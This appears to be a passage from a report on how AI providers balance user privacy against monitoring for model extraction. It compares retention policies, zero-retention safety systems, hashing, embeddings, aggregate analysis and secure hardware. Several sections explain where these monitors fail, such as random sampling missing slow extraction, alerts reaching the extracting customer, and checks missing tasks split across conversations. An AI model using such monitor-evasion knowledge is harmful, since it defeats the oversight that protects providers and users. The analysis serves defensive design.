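To link accounts, a provider needs more data than the conversations. An identity check may collect a passport, a photograph of the user's face and a home address, which together are more useful to a thief than most chat histories. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. A provider can reduce the risk by having a specialist company check the document and keeping only the result and the date in its own records. But the provider then can't tell later whether someone has used the same passport to open another account, unless one of the two companies keeps a digital fingerprint of the document.

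When companies share indicators of extraction, such as payment details or IP addresses, personal data spreads further. Anthropic said in its September report that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Sharing IP addresses can harm bystanders, because residential proxies send an extractor's traffic through other people's home connections. If a provider puts a home IP address on a shared list, several companies may start treating the household as suspicious, even though the people living there may not know that a program on their television or phone is relaying traffic. Lists that expire after a few weeks would limit the harm, since home IP addresses often change.

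Two companies can also look for matches without showing each other their full lists. With a technique called private set intersection, both encrypt their card or device codes so that only codes on both lists can be recognised. Each company learns which of its suspicious customers the other also suspects, and nothing about the rest. But the method normally finds only exact matches, so it would miss an operator who uses a new card for every account.

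Relay customers have the least say over their data. Someone who thought they were using Kimi through Moonshot's relay could have unknowingly sent source code or medical details to Anthropic. They had no agreement with Anthropic and no account there through which to delete anything, and Anthropic would rarely know who they were. Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires companies to inform people whose data they get from someone else, except where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

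Detecting the relay may cause its users' text to be stored for longer. Anthropic can keep text for up to two years if the text violates the company's usage policy, so a stranger's question could be kept longer because the relay broke the rules. A provider could avoid much of this by keeping only the relay's account records and a few samples as evidence. None of the published policies seems to have separate rules for people whose questions arrive through a relay.

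### The argument over zero retention in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its strongest models be stored for 30 days, even for business customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a jailbreak prompt until one works. By default, no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. Every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

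*OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, published by Channel Insider, quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Banks, hospitals and law firms often have rules about who may see their clients' information, so it is a problem for them if another company has a copy, even if that company handles it carefully.

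OpenAI took advantage of this on 19 August by previewing Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Within weeks, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The change was narrower than the reversal described in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for these models, but eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until they move to the new system.

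Both systems store the text with the customer and let software search it for patterns. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company says that its staff see only the category and severity of an alert, never the conversation. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text if it wants to appeal. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of the technical guide, describes what happens behind this:

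1. A classifier refers a suspicious request for storage, or a sampling rule selects one.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage.
3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index that shows where the record is, but no copy. If the customer manages its own key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

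Anthropic's version, which entered public beta in November, analyses a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Many of these customers wanted their own staff to review alerts, because those staff already had clearance to see the material. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the system sends the customer a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment.

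These designs protect confidential text much better than a provider's own 30-day log. They are less well suited to slow extraction, for several reasons. OpenAI's sampling is one. Suppose the rule selects 5% of requests at random and no classifier objects to any of ten revealing questions. The chance that the record contains even two of them is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 9%

If 5% of queries were sampled, a campaign of 10,000 questions would leave about 500 in the logs, which may be enough to reveal a pattern. OpenAI's actual sampling rate could be higher or lower. Sampling works much better against someone trying to extract a whole document store than against someone who wants one fact.

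Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer, which helps if an employee or a thief is misusing the account. But if the customer itself is copying the model, the alert goes to the extractor. Anthropic gives offensive cyber work, biological weapons and stolen credentials as examples of what the system looks for, but doesn't mention distillation. Anthropic still runs its checks on individual requests across all traffic, and OpenAI can use its limited signal to restrict a customer. Neither company has published how well these measures work against extraction.

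Separate storage also makes it harder to compare customers. The campaigns of 2026 looked like thousands of unrelated accounts, and evidence split across thousands of separate stores is no help until it is combined. Few fraudulent accounts would get zero-retention access, because providers approve those customers individually. An attacker would more realistically use a key stolen from an approved customer.

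OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models. It can then either store encrypted text that only software examines or, where there is a severe risk, let staff read flagged text. It promises written notice beforehand, which is fair to honest customers but also gives someone extracting data time to leave.

Most people get none of these protections. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*), and Anthropic's equivalent is for businesses. A patient who asks about an illness at home therefore has to rely on the provider's ordinary policy, even though a hospital can keep its questions about the same illness away from the provider's staff.

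Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (2026), a Chinese trade publication, that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some data. In his view, the two companies disagreed about how much original text a provider needs besides its alerts, not about whether to monitor. He also said that zero retention shifts the work of investigating an incident to the customer rather than removing it. Legal exposure shifts to the customer too. A bank whose conversations used to be deleted may now hold 30 days of them, and someone who sues the bank could request them.

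### Ways of storing less

| Method | What it hides | What becomes hard or impossible to find |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed identifiers | Card numbers and addresses, from people without the key | Similar but not identical details, and matches across a change of key |
| Scores and running totals | Questions and answers | Patterns that nobody decided to count |
| Embeddings | Exact wording, though not reliably | A fixed instruction inside otherwise varied requests |
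| Aggregate analysis | Individual conversations | One person working alone |
| Checks without storage | Everything, once the answer is sent | Extraction spread over separate conversations |
| Secure hardware | Text, from the provider's staff | Patterns that the approved program doesn't look for |

Hashing replaces an identifier with a fixed code, so a provider can tell that two accounts used the same card without storing the card number. A plain hash offers little protection for anything drawn from a short list. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older internet type (2³²), and an ordinary graphics card can hash all of them within seconds and look up the answer. The provider should therefore use a keyed hash:

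code = H(secret key, identifier)

Without the key, a thief can't build that list. If the provider changes the key every month and destroys the old one, even the provider can't connect a card used in March with the same card in May. This limits how much the provider can learn about honest customers, but it lets a patient operator reuse old cards. Under the GDPR, such codes are still personal data for a company that can connect them to people. The EU's highest court held in September 2025 that such data isn't always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to make that connection, which may make the codes easier to share.

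Scores and running totals hide the text completely, but they can be sensitive too. A stored label such as "possible biological weapons research" could harm a vaccine scientist more than the harmless question that triggered it. Neutral counts, such as the number of different documents an account has reached, would be safer to store than conclusions about a person's intentions.

#### Embeddings are not anonymous

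An embedding can reveal the text it was computed from, although it looks like a meaningless list of numbers and companies have often treated it as safe to keep. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that guesses a text, computes the embedding of the guess and uses its difference from the stolen embedding to correct the guess. After several rounds, the program recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. It could also recover patients' full names from the embeddings of clinical notes.

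Thirty-two tokens are about 24 English words, the length of many questions to a chatbot. Longer passages were much harder to recover word for word, though the program often recovered their general meaning. It also needed access to the software that had produced the embeddings. Adding a small amount of random noise to the embeddings reduced the quality of the reconstructions to about an eighth of its earlier level and made search results only about 2% worse. An attacker who trains on noisy embeddings might do better.

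Keeping the embedding model secret is a weaker protection than it once seemed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without any matching pairs of texts. They could then infer sensitive facts about the documents, though not usually the exact words. This probably also weakens a defence in which a provider applies the same secret rotation to all its embeddings. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so detectors such as the one by Liu and colleagues would still work, but it also preserves the relative positions that the translation depends on.

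#### Looking at groups instead of people

Aggregate analysis is meant to show what many users are doing without anyone reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few users, and a model describes each remaining group. Another check removes descriptions that could still identify someone. Staff see descriptions such as "help with debugging web applications" and how common each one is.

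Clio has already uncovered a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke the rules. A distillation campaign with a fixed style of prompt could be found in the same way. But to stop it, the provider has to trace the group of conversations back to particular accounts, so it must have kept some link between them. The rule that protects small groups would also hide the employee asking about Alden, since nobody else had the same interest.

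Khilar's detector suggests a way to combine the two levels. It works from embeddings, and it needs only the average and spread of all accounts' topic fingerprints from the preceding four weeks. It also needs the final scores from earlier weeks to set its threshold. One version uses eight weeks of scores and another uses all of them.

A provider could therefore presumably delete each week's individual embeddings once it had added them to these averages, keeping a record of how the population behaved without keeping what each person asked. Khilar didn't test such a system, and it would have drawbacks. Reviewers would have no text to check when a group was flagged, unless the provider kept that group's text a little longer. The provider also couldn't rerun an improved detector on old traffic. Khilar found the method that caught padded campaigns by reanalyzing the same 24 weeks of data, which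 would have been impossible with only the averages.

#### Checks that leave nothing behind

A filter can check a whole conversation without storing anything, because API customers usually resend the earlier messages with each new request. But it misses a forbidden task split across separate conversations.

A provider can enforce a volume limit without knowing who is asking. It gives each verified customer a fixed number of single-use digital tokens, and uses cryptography to ensure that it can't link a token to the customer who uses it. This prevents the provider from building a history of anyone's questions, but it also rules out every detector that compares a person's questions with one another. Such tokens would therefore suit a basic service better than an API that laboratories want to copy.

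#### Sealing the monitor in hardware

Software has to decrypt a conversation before it can analyse it, even if the provider's staff never see the result. The customer must therefore trust that only the approved software does so. Gogia considers verifying this the hard part, not the detection itself.

Secure hardware can provide some proof of which program is running. A protected part of the processor encrypts its memory so that even the people who run the machine can't read it. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program inside and signs it. In a step called remote attestation, the customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version auditors have examined. It releases the key to the customer's data only if both checks pass.

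The monitor can then store a long history while people see only its alerts. In principle, this preserves nearly all the detection ability of a full log, including comparisons between customers if they all agree to use the same program. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that such guarantees are stronger than policy promises alone. Tetali also lists the difficulties of deciding where to draw the trust boundary, handling appeals and incidents, and updating the software. Every new detection rule changes the program's fingerprint, so customers or auditors have to approve the program again, which could delay the response to a fast extraction campaign by days.

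The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use an attack called TEE.fail to extract secrets from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Cloud data centres are hard to enter, so the risk comes less from outside hackers than from a dishonest operator, whom the hardware is supposed to keep out.

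### A month of text, a year of embeddings or a year of totals

The account in the earlier example asks 50 extraction questions a day for 200 days, or 10,000 in all. The table compares three kinds of record that a provider might keep of it, and what each would reveal about other users.

| | Full text for 30 days | Embeddings for a year | Per-account totals for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains of the 10,000 questions | The last 1,500, readable | All of them, by meaning | A few numbers, such as queries sent and documents reached |
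| Campaign over many accounts | Visible by wording or meaning within the month | Visible by meaning, even if very slow | Visible only if the accounts share unusual totals |
| Ten questions about one secret | Readable, if someone looks in time | Findable, if someone knows the subject | Practically invisible |
| Warning sign discovered later | Search the last month | Search the year for similar questions | No search possible |
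| Evidence for a customer's appeal | The questions themselves | A rough idea of the subjects | Numbers only |
| What a thief gets | A month of conversations | Possibly most short questions from a year | Who used the service, how much and for what kind of task |
| What a court could demand | The month of text, and an end to deletion | The embeddings and the software that made them | The totals, and perhaps fuller records in future |

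In the worst case, the second design exposes the most user data. Someone who asks ten short questions a day leaves 300 questions in the text log and 3,650 in the embedding store. If a thief recovered 92% of the embedded questions, as Morris and colleagues did with test passages in their most successful tests, they would have about 3,360, or eleven times as many as the text log contains. The text log would also include the answers, which the embedding store might not. Noise and encryption would lower the risk, and real questions vary more in length than the test passages. Even so, a year of embeddings needs nearly the same protection as a year of text.

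In return, keeping a year of embeddings gives the provider the best chance of catching very slow extraction, but it isn't clear how often that would matter. Most of the reported campaigns sent so many requests that a month of records would contain plenty of evidence, and Khilar's detector compared each week with only the four before it. A year of embeddings would help most against one patient person with one account. Detectors also performed worst in that case when extraction was only a small part of the account's traffic.

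Totals are the easiest records to defend to a regulator because they don't include the text of anyone's questions. That also makes them the least useful to a plaintiff who needs to prove what someone asked. They work better for a company counting the documents each employee has opened than for a model provider trying to recognise a new distillation technique.

Of the three options, only keeping a month of text lets a reviewer read what a flagged customer wrote, and it limits a thief or a court to recent conversations. A court can override that limit, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. A provider could partly protect against this by encrypting each day's text under a separate key and destroying the key after 30 days, so that a later order couldn't recover old conversations. A court could still preserve future conversations by forbidding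 the provider to destroy their keys.
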